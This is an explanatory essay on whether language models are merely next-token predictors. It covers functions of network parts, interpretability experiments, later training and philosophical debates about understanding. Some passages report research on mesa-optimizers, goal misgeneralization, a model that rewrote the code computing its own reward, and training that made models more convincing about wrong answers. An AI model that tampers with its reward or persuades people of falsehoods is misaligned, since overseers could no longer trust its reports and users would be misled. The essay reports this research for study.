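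The networks with longer histories also predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. The objective therefore favoured Kepler's method over Newton's here. Liu and colleagues call the elliptical networks curve-fitters and the others physicists. The first label is a little too dismissive, since the length and width of an orbit are real facts about it. The study used probes but did not edit the encoded forces or ellipses to see whether the predictions changed.

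Vafa and colleagues found evidence that Othello networks have a fragile internal board. When they trained a network further to reconstruct the board, its reconstruction often had some discs wrong but still implied exactly the right set of legal moves. A perfect predictor would have to distinguish such boards from the real ones, but the networks seem to have learned mainly the distinctions that most often affect their loss.

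### What architecture, data and optimiser contribute

In the addition and orbit experiments, the objective left the mechanism open, and the architecture largely determined it through how attention worked and how many earlier positions the network could use.

The way data is divided into tokens also affects what a network learns. Vafa and colleagues split each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token. The tokens for neighbouring intervals start training with unrelated lists of numbers, so the network has to learn from the data that the intervals are neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that a linear map could recover the intervals' positions from the trained network with an $R^2$ of only 0.86. A network that can't represent position accurately will struggle to calculate distance, let alone the force that depends on it.

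In smaller networks trained on a simpler wave, they found that the error of this learned map followed

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens and $V$ the number of intervals. Ten times more data reduces the error about 14-fold, and ten times more intervals increases it about 21-fold. The benefit of more data shrank in larger experiments, so the formula probably shouldn't be applied far beyond the networks that produced it.

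The optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, affects which of several equally good solutions a network reaches. In the rain network, the starting weights alone determined whether it relied on "clouds" or "umbrella". Zhong and colleagues suspect that weight decay made the Pizza network rely less on the three of its six circles that contributed little to its final answers.

This complicates the etiological account of function. Training may have kept a network's ellipse-fitting part because that part lowered the loss. But the loss has the same formula whether the network fits ellipses or calculates forces, so an explanation of why it does one rather than the other has to mention the 100 positions.

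### Functions and goals

The claim that a language model is "just trying to predict the next word" is about the goal of the whole system, not the functions of its parts. A goal, unlike an etiological function, is an outcome that a system steers towards, changing its behaviour when something gets in the way. A system can have a function without a goal, as a corkscrew does, or a goal that differs from its function. A guide dog's function is to lead its owner safely, but its goal may be to get a biscuit.

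*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) applies this distinction to machine learning. Training optimises every network for some objective, but the network itself may or may not optimise for anything. An ordinary image classifier doesn't, even though training selected its weights for a low error rate. In principle, training could produce a network that runs its own search, comparing possible actions by some standard and picking the best. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimizer and the training procedure that produced it the base optimizer.

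A mesa-optimizer's standard may differ from the training objective. Suppose two chess networks play the same moves in every training position. One has stored good responses to familiar patterns, and the other looks ahead and compares outcomes. They get the same training score, so we can't tell from the score which one searches. If several standards would have picked the same moves, we also can't tell which standard the second network uses.

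### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to avoid obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward.

Di Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels with the coin always at the end, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, going to the end had always earned the same reward as going to the coin, so the reward favoured neither.

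A follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), illustrates why a success rate can be misleading evidence that an agent is partly pursuing the coin. Its agent trained on 100,000 levels and then got the misplaced coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because a character that runs through a level often hits the coin by accident. The researchers think the trained agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava. They also saw it run straight past coins.

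More varied training largely solves the problem. In Di Langosco and colleagues' experiments, agents missed the coin less often when more of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere in new levels.

On the etiological account, the agent's habit of running right is arguably for getting coins, because getting coins earned the reward that reinforced the habit. But the agent steers towards the end of the level, so its goal, if it has one, differs from the habit's function. It might have learned only to keep moving right and jump over things, and testing it on levels that end on the left would help distinguish these possibilities. The experiment doesn't establish that the agent is a mesa-optimizer, because it doesn't show whether the agent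 compares possible actions internally.

### Does training on reward make a system want reward?

*Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 essay by the AI researcher Alex Turner, argues that in the most common methods of reinforcement learning, reward is a number that the training program uses to change the weights. Turner thinks people mistake it for a prize that the agent learns to pursue. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. Those computations might be about coins, walls or anything else that happened to work, and needn't be about reward. An agent could even predict that pressing a certain button would give it the maximum reward and still not press it, if training had never reinforced pressing buttons.

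CoinRun fits this account well, since reward produced an agent that pursued neither the reward nor the coin. But Turner argues against assuming that a trained agent will seek reward, and doesn't prove that it won't. Some programs do steer towards what training rewarded. AlphaZero, for example, plays chess by looking ahead and favouring the moves with the best predicted result.

Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from advanced AI, argued in 2022 that varied training could push a capable system towards seeking reward. Going right fails once the coin moves, and going to the coin fails once the game changes, but doing whatever earns reward succeeds in every training task. The argument is serious when applied to systems that can work out how people score them, which the CoinRun agent couldn't do. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), by Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, provides some evidence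 that this can happen. They trained a language model on a series of tasks with scoring that it could exploit, and it occasionally went on to rewrite the code that calculated its own reward.

Turner's point is stronger for pre-training. A system that wanted a low prediction loss would have a reason to write text that is easy to predict, such as the same word over and over. But the text in pre-training is fixed, so gradient descent never reinforces influencing what comes next. Small pre-trained models do sometimes get stuck repeating a phrase, but induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, explain this more simply than a wish to make the next token easier to predict.

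## Do later stages of training change what the parts are for?

Developers train every chatbot further after pre-training, and much of this later training rewards something other than matching an existing text. If a part's function depends on why training kept it, later training could give an old part a new function.

### Training on preferences and on checkable answers

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model writes several replies to the same prompt, and paid raters rank them by criteria such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. Raters can't rank every reply that training requires, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict their rankings. If replies A and B get the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

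$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

A lead of one point therefore means a 73% chance. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to write replies that score highly.

Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the model's earlier probabilities, because otherwise the model may drift into odd replies that happen to score well. If $\pi_0$ gives the earlier probabilities and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of this training is

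$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the reply, and $Z$ a number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.7 as the capital of Australia and "Canberra" 0.3. With a reward of 1 for "Canberra", 0 for "Sydney" and a $\beta$ of 0.5, "Canberra" rises to 0.76. If it had started at 0.03, the same reward would have raised it only to 0.19. The old probabilities remain as a factor in the new ones.

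For mathematics and programming, developers can replace the raters with a program that checks answers. Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times and gets it right twice. The average score is 0.25, so the right attempts are 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the right attempts and lowers it for those in the wrong ones, in proportion to these differences. A correct solution earns full reward even if nobody has written it down before. Many developers weaken or drop the penalty at this stage.

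Later training used to take a tiny share of the computation, but its share is no longer negligible. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model of December 2024 took about 2.8 million hours of processor time, with only 5,000 hours, or less than 0.2%, for later training. A year later, it reported that later training for V3.2 used more than 10% as much computation as pre-training. When xAI presented Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed reinforcement learning using about as much computation as pre-training. Leading companies seldom publish the split, so an exact share for 2026 isn't available.

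The amount of computation used in a training stage is an imperfect measure of its influence, though. Pre-training provides a correct answer at every token, while in later training an attempt at a maths problem may be thousands of tokens long and receive a single score.

### Play-Doh and WD-40

Grzankowski and colleagues argue that later training makes a language model more than a next-token predictor, because a thing's function can change. Their example is Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner. When children started playing with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds and sold it as a toy. Grzankowski and colleagues say it is now a toy, rather than a cleaner that people use as a toy.

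Grzankowski and colleagues contrast Play-Doh with WD-40, which was designed to displace water from machine parts. Many people use WD-40 to lubricate hinges and loosen rust, but there is little evidence that the company has changed the basic product to make it better at either. They conclude that it is still just a water displacer. They consider language models more like Play-Doh, because developers adjust the models to answer questions, give advice and tell jokes.

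The verdict on WD-40 is too strict, at least on an etiological account. Selection can maintain a trait without altering it, so zebra stripes can be for deterring flies even if they haven't changed recently. If the company has kept making WD-40 partly because customers buy it as a lubricant, then today's cans exist partly because earlier cans lubricated. Lubricating is then one of WD-40's functions by Millikan's test for copying, even if the formula has never changed. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* would count lubricating as a function more directly, since its account requires only that people use the product to lubricate.

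A part of a network that later training leaves unchanged could still gain a function, if training kept it because of a new effect. So researchers can't tell whether functions have changed just by measuring how much the weights have changed.

The Play-Doh analogy has a different limitation, because Play-Doh is a whole product. Whatever kept the wallpaper cleaner soft enough to roll along a wall presumably also keeps the toy soft enough to shape, so that ingredient kept the same job when the product's function changed. The argument gives a good reason to think that a chatbot as a whole is for answering questions, but it doesn't show whether any part of it has a new function.

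### The gene's-eye view

Grzankowski and colleagues' second argument would apply even to a model with no later training. They compare the autocomplete view with the gene's-eye view of evolution, which the biologist George Williams set out in 1966 and Richard Dawkins made famous. The gene's-eye view holds that natural selection acts only on genes. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that supporters of both views explain how something is assembled and assume they have explained everything about it.

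Some genes spread by making extra copies of themselves within the genome, often at the organism's expense. To understand them, biologists have to consider both selection on the single gene and selection on the whole genome, which favours keeping the genome in working order. The philosopher David Hull therefore distinguished replicators, which are copied, from interactors, such as organisms, whose interactions with their environment determine which replicators spread. In the analogy, a model assembles text from tokens much as evolution assembles organisms from genes. The model can do this well only because it has learned how tokens depend on one another across sentences and paragraphs.

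The analogy is loose. Tokens don't gain anything by appearing in a sentence, so nothing in a language model corresponds to a gene that spreads at the organism's expense. Grzankowski and colleagues also overstate how discredited the gene's-eye view is, since many evolutionary biologists still find it useful.

Supporters of the gene's-eye view can accept that hearts are for pumping. So even if the autocomplete view were the gene's-eye view applied to networks, and were correct, it wouldn't follow that the parts only predict tokens.

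Grzankowski and colleagues add that a system that predicted each token from only the previous one might deserve the label "mere next token predictor", whereas attention heads let a model use many earlier tokens. But the pre-training objective is to predict a token from all the tokens before it, so someone defending the label can say the heads serve that objective. Grzankowski and colleagues are right that we can't explain how a model predicts so well without describing structure larger than a token. The experiments on rhymes and line breaks support this better than the comparison with genes.

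### Truth as an "ultimate" function

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, make a more specific claim about later training. They ask whether a model's internal states can be about things in the world, and not only about words, without a human interpreter. They set two conditions, which the published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), keeps:

- The state carries information about the thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes.
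- A history of learning or selection has given the state the function of carrying that information.

Language models can meet the first condition fairly easily, because people who live in the world wrote the training text. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can think about it because we learned about it from others. The second condition is harder to meet, since pre-training rewards only matching the text.

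Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish two kinds of function. A model's *proximate* function is to predict the next token, and its success at this depends only on language. Its *ultimate* functions are the broader things it is supposed to achieve by predicting tokens, such as describing the world accurately.

Biologists use "proximate" and "ultimate" in nearly the opposite way to Coelho Mollo and Millière. A proximate explanation of birdsong describes the hormones and brain cells that produce it, and an ultimate explanation describes why natural selection favoured singing. In biologists' terms, the fact that a part improved next-token prediction would belong to the ultimate explanation of why a pre-trained network has it.

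Their main candidate for an ultimate function comes from human feedback. If raters prefer true replies to false ones, then the reward depends on how the world is, and training gives the model the function of producing true statements. A model that names Sydney as Australia's capital has then failed to perform that function, even if most people would have written the same. A model can have this function without being very accurate. Prey animals often react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm does far less harm than a missed predator, but they are still representing predators.

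In a 2026 blog post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière apply the idea to a model's parts. They argue that internal states that help the model give true answers persist through further training because those states carry information that matters for success.

Coelho Mollo and Millière tentatively suggest that a prompt can supply a function for as long as the model is processing it. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave models examples that paired colour words with numerical colour codes, such as "red" with 255, 0, 0, and then asked for the codes of other colours. The right answer depends on the colours. Some researchers have also argued that learning from examples in a prompt works like gradient descent, although the weights don't change.

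This is a strange sort of function because it lasts only from the prompt to the reply, which leaves no time for training to preserve a part for serving it. The comparison with gradient descent also comes largely from simplified networks. It is simpler to say that the user has given the model a task and that parts with older functions help carry it out.

They also suggest that pre-training alone might be enough to produce a further function in a few areas, such as board games. The most efficient way to predict the moves in Othello transcripts is to learn the rules and track the board, so a network trained to predict tokens also acquires the function of predicting legal moves.

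Othello is an unusually favourable case because a list of moves determines the position on the board, so a model that tracks the moves correctly can't be wrong about the discs. The argument may extend to chess or to computer programs, where the text also determines what happens. But it gives little support to the idea that part of a model has the function of tracking capital cities, because a sentence about a capital can be false.

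### Do raters reward truth?

Raters reward what they believe to be true. If they all thought Sydney was the capital of Australia, training on their ratings would favour "Sydney", just as Williams concludes that pre-training favours the probable continuation whether or not it is true.

Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that raters usually believe Canberra is Australia's capital because it is. But a model gets the full reward for a convincing falsehood, so human feedback rewards persuasiveness over truth where the two differ.

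In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues used human feedback to train models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. The models became better at convincing people but not at the tasks themselves. After the training, people accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on the passage questions and 18 on the programs. The training evidently strengthened some parts of the models that are for winning approval.

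Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects more broadly that the model's history is connected to the world only through the raters. A frog whose detector misfires goes hungry, but a language model has no such contact with the things it describes. However, selection can give something a function without that direct contact. Shepherds bred sheepdogs by judging how well they herded, and the dogs' instincts are still for herding. The shepherds' judgement could establish this function because it closely matched how well the dogs actually herded. The important question is therefore how closely raters' judgement matches the truth, which varies with the subject.

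Training on checkable answers provides better evidence for Coelho Mollo and Millière's view than the training on human feedback that they emphasise. A program that tests whether a model's code sorts a list isn't influenced by a confident tone, as a human rater might be. Apart from mistakes and gaps in the tests, the reward depends on whether the code works. So if a part survives this training because it leads to working code, there is good reason to think it is for something other than matching text, though only in areas where such tests exist.

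Grindrod finds it odd that a "relatively marginal procedure" should determine whether a model has meaningful states. GPT-3 was impressive before any fine-tuning, and beat older fine-tuned models on many language tasks. But as Coelho Mollo and Millière later replied, a procedure can contribute little to a system's ability and still set what counts as success. Fine-tuning is also less marginal than it was, and they describe it in their blog post as more and more central to what models can do.

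They accept a stranger consequence of their view. Two models could, by an extraordinary coincidence, have exactly the same weights even though one was trained with pre-training and human feedback and the other with pre-training alone. On their account, some internal states of the first model are about the world, while the same states in the second may not be. If so, no experiment on the finished models could detect the difference, although experiments can show whether later training changes what the parts contribute.

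### Do the parts change?

In 2024 Nikhil Prakash and colleagues studied how the model Llama-7B keeps track of which objects are in which boxes. In a typical text, the apple is in Box F and the computer is in Box B, and the model is later asked what Box F contains. The researchers compared the model with three fine-tuned versions, one trained on conversations and two on arithmetic. All four models used largely the same attention heads to track the objects, and those heads worked in the same way in each model.

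The two versions trained on arithmetic were better at the box task. When the researchers copied activity from the improved heads into the original model, it improved too. Most of the gain came from keeping better track of where the correct box appeared in the text. Later training had strengthened an existing circuit without changing its function.

In another 2024 study, Andrew Lee and colleagues trained GPT-2 on pairs of texts to prefer the less toxic one. The model then wrote far less toxic text, but the parts that promoted toxic words had barely changed. The training had shifted other activity so that these parts seldom became active. When the researchers made them easier to activate, the toxic text came back. The parts had largely lost their causal role in ordinary use.

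Other parts seem to acquire new roles. In 2025, Jake Ward and colleagues studied backtracking, in which a model interrupts its own reasoning to reconsider a step. They found a direction in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B that caused backtracking when they added it to a reasoning version of the model, but not when they added it to the original. So the direction existed before the reasoning training, but it contributed to backtracking only afterwards. The reasoning version had learned by imitating text from DeepSeek-R1, using the same kind of loss as pre-training, so a part's role can change even if the formula for the loss doesn't.

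Constantin Venhoff and colleagues similarly concluded in 2025 that later training mostly teaches a model *when* to use abilities it already has. They added selected directions to the activity of models without reasoning training. This closed up to 91% of the gap with reasoning models on mathematics problems, without changing the weights and by intervening at only about 12% of tokens.

Later training often changes the weights only a little. Sagnik Mukherjee and colleagues found in 2025 that reinforcement learning altered only 5 to 30% of the weights in the models they examined. Hanqing Zhu and colleagues later attributed part of this to rounding, because the format used to store the weights can't record very small changes. A small change in the right weights can still change what a whole circuit does, so these figures are poor evidence about whether the parts' functions changed.

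Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities. Yang Yue and colleagues gave models many attempts at each problem. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but with hundreds of attempts the original models caught up and often overtook them. A model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256, so training that raises the 2% to 60% may only make an existing ability reliable. However, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model for much longer and found tasks that it could do but the original model couldn't, no matter how many attempts the original had. Yein Park and colleagues report that later training makes some attention heads important that weren't before. All three studies date from 2025, and the answer may depend on how long developers train a model and on what.

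When later training reuses a part, tracing the part's chain of effects is more helpful than choosing between an old function and a new one. Suppose pre-training produced a part that carries the one in addition, and reinforcement learning then kept it because it led to correct answers. Carrying used to matter because it raised the probability of the next token in a text, and now it matters because it earns reward. The first effect in the chain, carrying the one, is the same, but the last has changed. If only the first effect counts as a function, as Fagerberg and Garson hold, the part's function hasn't changed. If every effect counts, the part has gained a function and may also have kept its old one.

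Whether a part keeps its old function of predicting text depends partly on whether later training penalises the model for moving away from its earlier probabilities. If it does, training still favours parts that help to reproduce those probabilities. A reward for correct answers does not by itself favour matching text. On Godfrey-Smith's view that only recent selection counts, a long enough run of training without the penalty could therefore end the part's function of predicting text.

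The direction involved in backtracking is closer to co-option in biology. Its contribution changed near the start of the chain, so it gained a new causal role as soon as the reasoning version began using it. It gained a new etiological function only if training then kept it for that use, which the experiment didn't test.

### Embers of autoregression

The best evidence that pre-training still shapes a chatbot's behaviour comes from *Embers of Autoregression*, which Thomas McCoy and colleagues released in 2023. They reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is probable text, even on tasks where probability is irrelevant.

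One task in "Embers of Autoregression" was decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "stay" becomes "fgnl". The same steps decode any message, however improbable, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and only 13% when it was an improbable one. GPT-4 had already been trained on human feedback, so this later training hadn't removed the effect.

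McCoy and colleagues repeated the tests in 2024 on o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It did much better than earlier models, but its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also tended to write more reasoning when the answer was improbable. The frequency of the task itself mattered much less than it had for earlier models, except on harder versions.

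We would expect these results from the formula for human feedback, which multiplies the old probabilities by a factor for reward rather than replacing them. The results are evidence against the view that later training turns a predictor into a different kind of system, because some of what pre-training built to favour probable text clearly still affects the answers, even when it makes them wrong.

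GPT-4 must have decoded something to get 13% of the improbable sentences right, because there are far too many possible sentences to guess one. These results therefore don't show that the parts only favour probable text. A more natural explanation is that some parts decode the letters unreliably while others favour likely words, and the combination works best when the message is an ordinary sentence. A person reading bad handwriting does something similar, and makes the same kind of mistake when a word is unusual.

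GPT-4 and o1-preview are several generations old. A current model that can write and run a short program should decode almost any shift cipher, so the low scores have probably disappeared. The preference for probable text could still remain. A model can pass every test by checking and correcting its first guess, and the preference would then appear only in that guess or in how much reasoning the model needed to correct it.

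## Does training on prediction show that a language model does not understand?

People who call a language model autocomplete often mean that it doesn't understand what it writes. That claim concerns the mind of the whole system rather than the functions of its parts, and it needs a premise about what understanding requires. Some critics leave that premise out, while others have argued for one carefully.

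### Arguments that rely on "just"

The redescription fallacy, as Millière and Buckner define it, applies to arguments about minds as well as mechanisms. A piano can produce harmony even though it is a set of hammers hitting strings, and a brain can think even though it is a set of cells firing. Describing a language model as a next-token predictor therefore rules out understanding only if there is evidence that nothing fitting that description could understand. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) find two mistakes in the usual argument that next-token predictors cannot understand. Critics ignore later training, and they treat the training objective as a complete description of what the system does.

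In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) discuss two forms of "Justaism", the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's name for dismissing language models as "just a" something. The first is "it's just a next-token predictor", and they reply that by the same reasoning people are "just next-child producers". The second is "it's just a machine". Anyone can make this objection true by defining thought as something only humans do, but researchers who had defined it that way would have learned much less about animals.

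They object to critics who give no arguments, and they explicitly exempt those who do, such as John Searle, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. They do not themselves argue that language models think.

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) reject what they call the "Just an X" fallacy and take the opposite extreme, that systems like ChatGPT have understanding, beliefs, desires and intentions. They start from observations of behaviour, such as that ChatGPT answers questions. Behaviour alone is a risky basis for this view. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up every reply in an enormous stored list, and most philosophers agree that it wouldn't be intelligent. Language models differ from Block's machine because they write sentences that nobody has written before, but his example is still a good reason to care about what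 happens inside them.

### The octopus on the telegraph line

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, supply the missing premise by defining meaning. Let $E$ be the expressions of a language and $I$ the communicative intents that people use them to convey, such as getting someone to open a window. Meaning is then a relation between the two:

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

Bender and Koller treat meaning as a relation $M$, a set of pairs $(e, i)$ that each match an expression $e$ with an intent $i$. On their account, understanding $e$ means working out $i$. Intents concern things outside language, such as a window the speaker wants opened. A system trained only on text receives many expressions but no intents, so they conclude that it can't learn the relation, however much text it gets.

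They illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, who live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is so good at statistics that it learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

The octopus does well at small talk. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, but it can reply "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say that about similar messages. Then a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller think the octopus would fail here, because a useful answer requires connecting words with real things. In their view, its earlier replies made sense only because A gave them a meaning.

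The story combines a prediction about behaviour with a claim about meaning, and the prediction now looks wrong. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear question, and it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice. Their training includes more than prediction, but most of their information about bears presumably comes from text, and Bender and Koller held that no amount of text would be enough.

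If a model proves a new theorem, that refutes claims that such systems can't do so, but not the claim that they don't understand what they have proved. Bender and Koller consider programs that learn to translate from separate texts in two languages, without matched translations. If these became as accurate as ordinary translation programs, that would seem to contradict Bender and Koller's conclusion about meaning. They suggest that it might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. This reply is consistent, but it makes their view hard to test, since they could say the same about any task that a model learns from text.

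Bender and Koller's example about programming is easier to test. Suppose developers train a model on all the Java programs on GitHub but never show it one running. Bender and Koller argue that the model couldn't work out a program's output, because the text doesn't contain that information. They concede that some programs include tests that state the correct output for a given input, but they say developers would have to equip the model to recognise such tests. That seems wrong, because if a text contains "(4 + 5) * 3 ==" followed by the answer, a network that computes 27 gets a lower loss, and gradient descent can produce such a network without anyone pointing out the test. Ordinary English also contains many clues to what people meant, such as requests followed by accounts of what somebody did in response.

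The argument also applies to fewer systems than people often suppose. Bender and Koller accept that a model could learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, or from conversations that record whether the listener understood. Developers now train many chatbots on images as well as text, and on people's ratings of their replies.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that a language model's text isn't grounded in communicative intent, a model of the world or a model of the reader's mind, and couldn't be, because the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener". They call the model a "stochastic parrot" because, on their account, it strings words together according to probability, without reference to meaning. They add that readers automatically imagine an author with beliefs and intentions, so a text can seem coherent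 whatever produced it.

The point about readers is a good reason to distrust the impression that a chatbot understands. The training data is a much weaker reason to conclude that it doesn't, especially if understanding means having a model of the world. The Othello network's training data never included a board, but the network developed an internal representation of one and used it to choose moves.

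### Belief and the means to check it

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, distinguishes the bare model, which only gives probabilities for the next token, from the larger system that contains it, such as a chatbot. When someone gives the bare model "The first person to walk on the Moon was", Shanahan thinks they are really asking which words are likely to come next in human text. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer to that question, just as "little star" is a good answer for "Twinkle twinkle". Knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" isn't the same as knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Shanahan illustrates the difference with the nursery rhyme. Someone can know that "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle twinkle", but it makes no sense to say that they know *that twinkle twinkle little*.

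It at least makes sense to ask whether a whole chatbot has beliefs, but Shanahan answers no for a simple one, because it can't compare what it writes with the world. A person who says that Burundi is south of Rwanda can check by looking at a map or asking a friend. Shanahan accepts that training may produce complicated mechanisms inside a model, and that a model contains knowledge as an encyclopedia does. But he argues that those mechanisms, whatever they are, "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth" of the sentences the model predicts.

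Shanahan's claim is too strong if it means that nothing inside a model could distinguish a true answer from a likely one. A pre-trained network might retrieve the correct capital of a country before writing the wrong one that a careless author would have given. The claim is more plausible if it means that a system with no access to the world can't check and correct the information it has stored.

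Grzankowski, Downes and Forber cited Shanahan as a source of the view that language models only predict tokens. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, rejects that reading and regrets some of the original paper's wording. That paper said that developers can "reduce" many intelligent tasks to next-token prediction, and Shanahan now prefers "cast as". For Shanahan, the question was always how appropriate the word "belief" is, and it becomes more appropriate as a system gains senses and ways to act. A simple chatbot can't look to see whether a pot is full of water. A chatbot that sees images and searches the web is closer to being able to, and one that controls a robot is closer still.

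On this view, how developers trained a model matters less than what the finished system can do. A pre-trained model could have no beliefs on its own and still be the main component of a robot that has beliefs.

### Outputs without intentions

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that a chatbot's sentences have no meaning. Their premises are that a sentence has meaning only if whoever produces it has certain intentions, and that language models can't have such intentions.

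For the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for an animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." It is actually a cricket bat, as everyone else can see, so her listeners will naturally think she means the cricket bat. But most people would judge that Sita said something false, so her intention seems to determine what she said. Hattiangadi and Schoubye then extend this to unambiguous words, arguing that any string of letters could mean anything in some possible language, so something about the speaker has to connect it with English. They require the speaker to have an internal representation of the thing, and this representation must explain the choice of words, but the speaker doesn't need to have a conscious thought.

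Their case for the second premise starts with the claim that a model gives "bat" the same list of numbers whether the word refers to the animal or the equipment, so nothing in the model could settle which it means. The list is the same only where the token enters the network. As Millière and Buckner explain, attention changes it at each layer according to the surrounding words.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that because all of a model's training is in predicting tokens, any implicit beliefs it has are about which tokens go together, and any implicit intention it has is to predict the next one. This applies the autocomplete argument to beliefs instead of functions. But the Texas features that led Claude to write "Austin" are an internal representation that explains a choice of word, which is roughly what Hattiangadi and Schoubye ask for. They could reply that the features represented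 only the word "Texas" and not the state.

They have a better argument for that reply. If a community spoke English*, a language with the same grammar as English but quite different meanings, and its texts were statistically identical to ours, a model trained on them would end up with the same weights as one trained on ours. The weights therefore don't depend on what the words mean.

Philosophers who think that a word's reference depends on its history can accept this. Mandelkern and Linzen, whom Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss, imagine someone who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, which Gödel actually proved. If the reader repeats the claim, they say something false about Peano, even if they know nothing else about him. A model that learned the name from human text might refer to Peano in the same way, and a model with the same weights in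 the other community might refer to something else.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others do. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark isn't talking about the emperor. If this is right, English* doesn't settle the question, which again depends on whether a model can have implicit intentions.

They don't deny that people learn from chatbots. Readers give the text an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. If a chatbot mentions bats when someone asks which mammals can fly, the reader assumes the chatbot means the animals.

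### Four ways to debunk a mental state

A debunking argument uses a system's history or mechanism to remove the reason for crediting it with a mental capacity. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, sort such arguments in two ways: by whether they cite training or mechanism, and by whether they conclude that the mental state is superfluous as an explanation or that the system can't have it. They give an example of each:

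| | The mental state is superfluous | The mental state is excluded |
|---|---|---|
| **Training** | A model reports conscious experiences, but training on human descriptions of experience fully explains the reports. | A model writes coherent text, but only a history of learning among speakers, by working out their intentions, gives understanding. |
| **Mechanism** | A model seems to assert things, but successful next-token prediction explains this without beliefs. | A model treats "pain" in a game as something to avoid, but it only multiplies matrices, and pain requires a body. |

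An argument that a model lacks a mental state must show that the state requires something the model doesn't have. Bender, Gebru and colleagues make such an argument about coherent text. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a model may well learn to represent people's intentions, because this helps it predict what they write and because training on human ratings rewards it for anticipating what they want. On pain, they point out that cognitive scientists disagree about whether experience requires a body. The fact that a model multiplies matrices also seems irrelevant to the argument about pain, since the same multiplications could control a robot.

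They call the prospects for such arguments "bleak", which is too harsh. A disputed premise can still be true, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue for theirs. But these arguments depend mainly on a theory of meaning or pain. The training objective supports them only if it shows that a model lacks what the theory requires.

An argument that a mental state is superfluous has to meet two conditions:

- *Competition*: accepting the debunking explanation means rejecting the mental one.
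- *Better Explanation*: the debunking explanation is the better of the two.

Suppose a model names Canberra as the capital of Australia however the question is phrased, and someone concludes that it believes this. A critic replies that the model is only predicting tokens. The model may be predicting tokens without that ruling out the belief. We can explain a person's answer by describing how their brain cells fired, and hardly anyone concludes that the person had no belief. The critic has to either deny that people have beliefs on the same grounds or explain why this kind of explanation rules out belief only in machines.

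Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, makes this point with three levels of description from the cognitive scientist David Marr. The purpose of our sense of temperature is to detect when the surroundings are too hot or too cold. Its method is to compare signals from sensors for warmth and cold, and its physical form is in the nerves. A complete account of the nerves doesn't make the descriptions of its purpose and method false.

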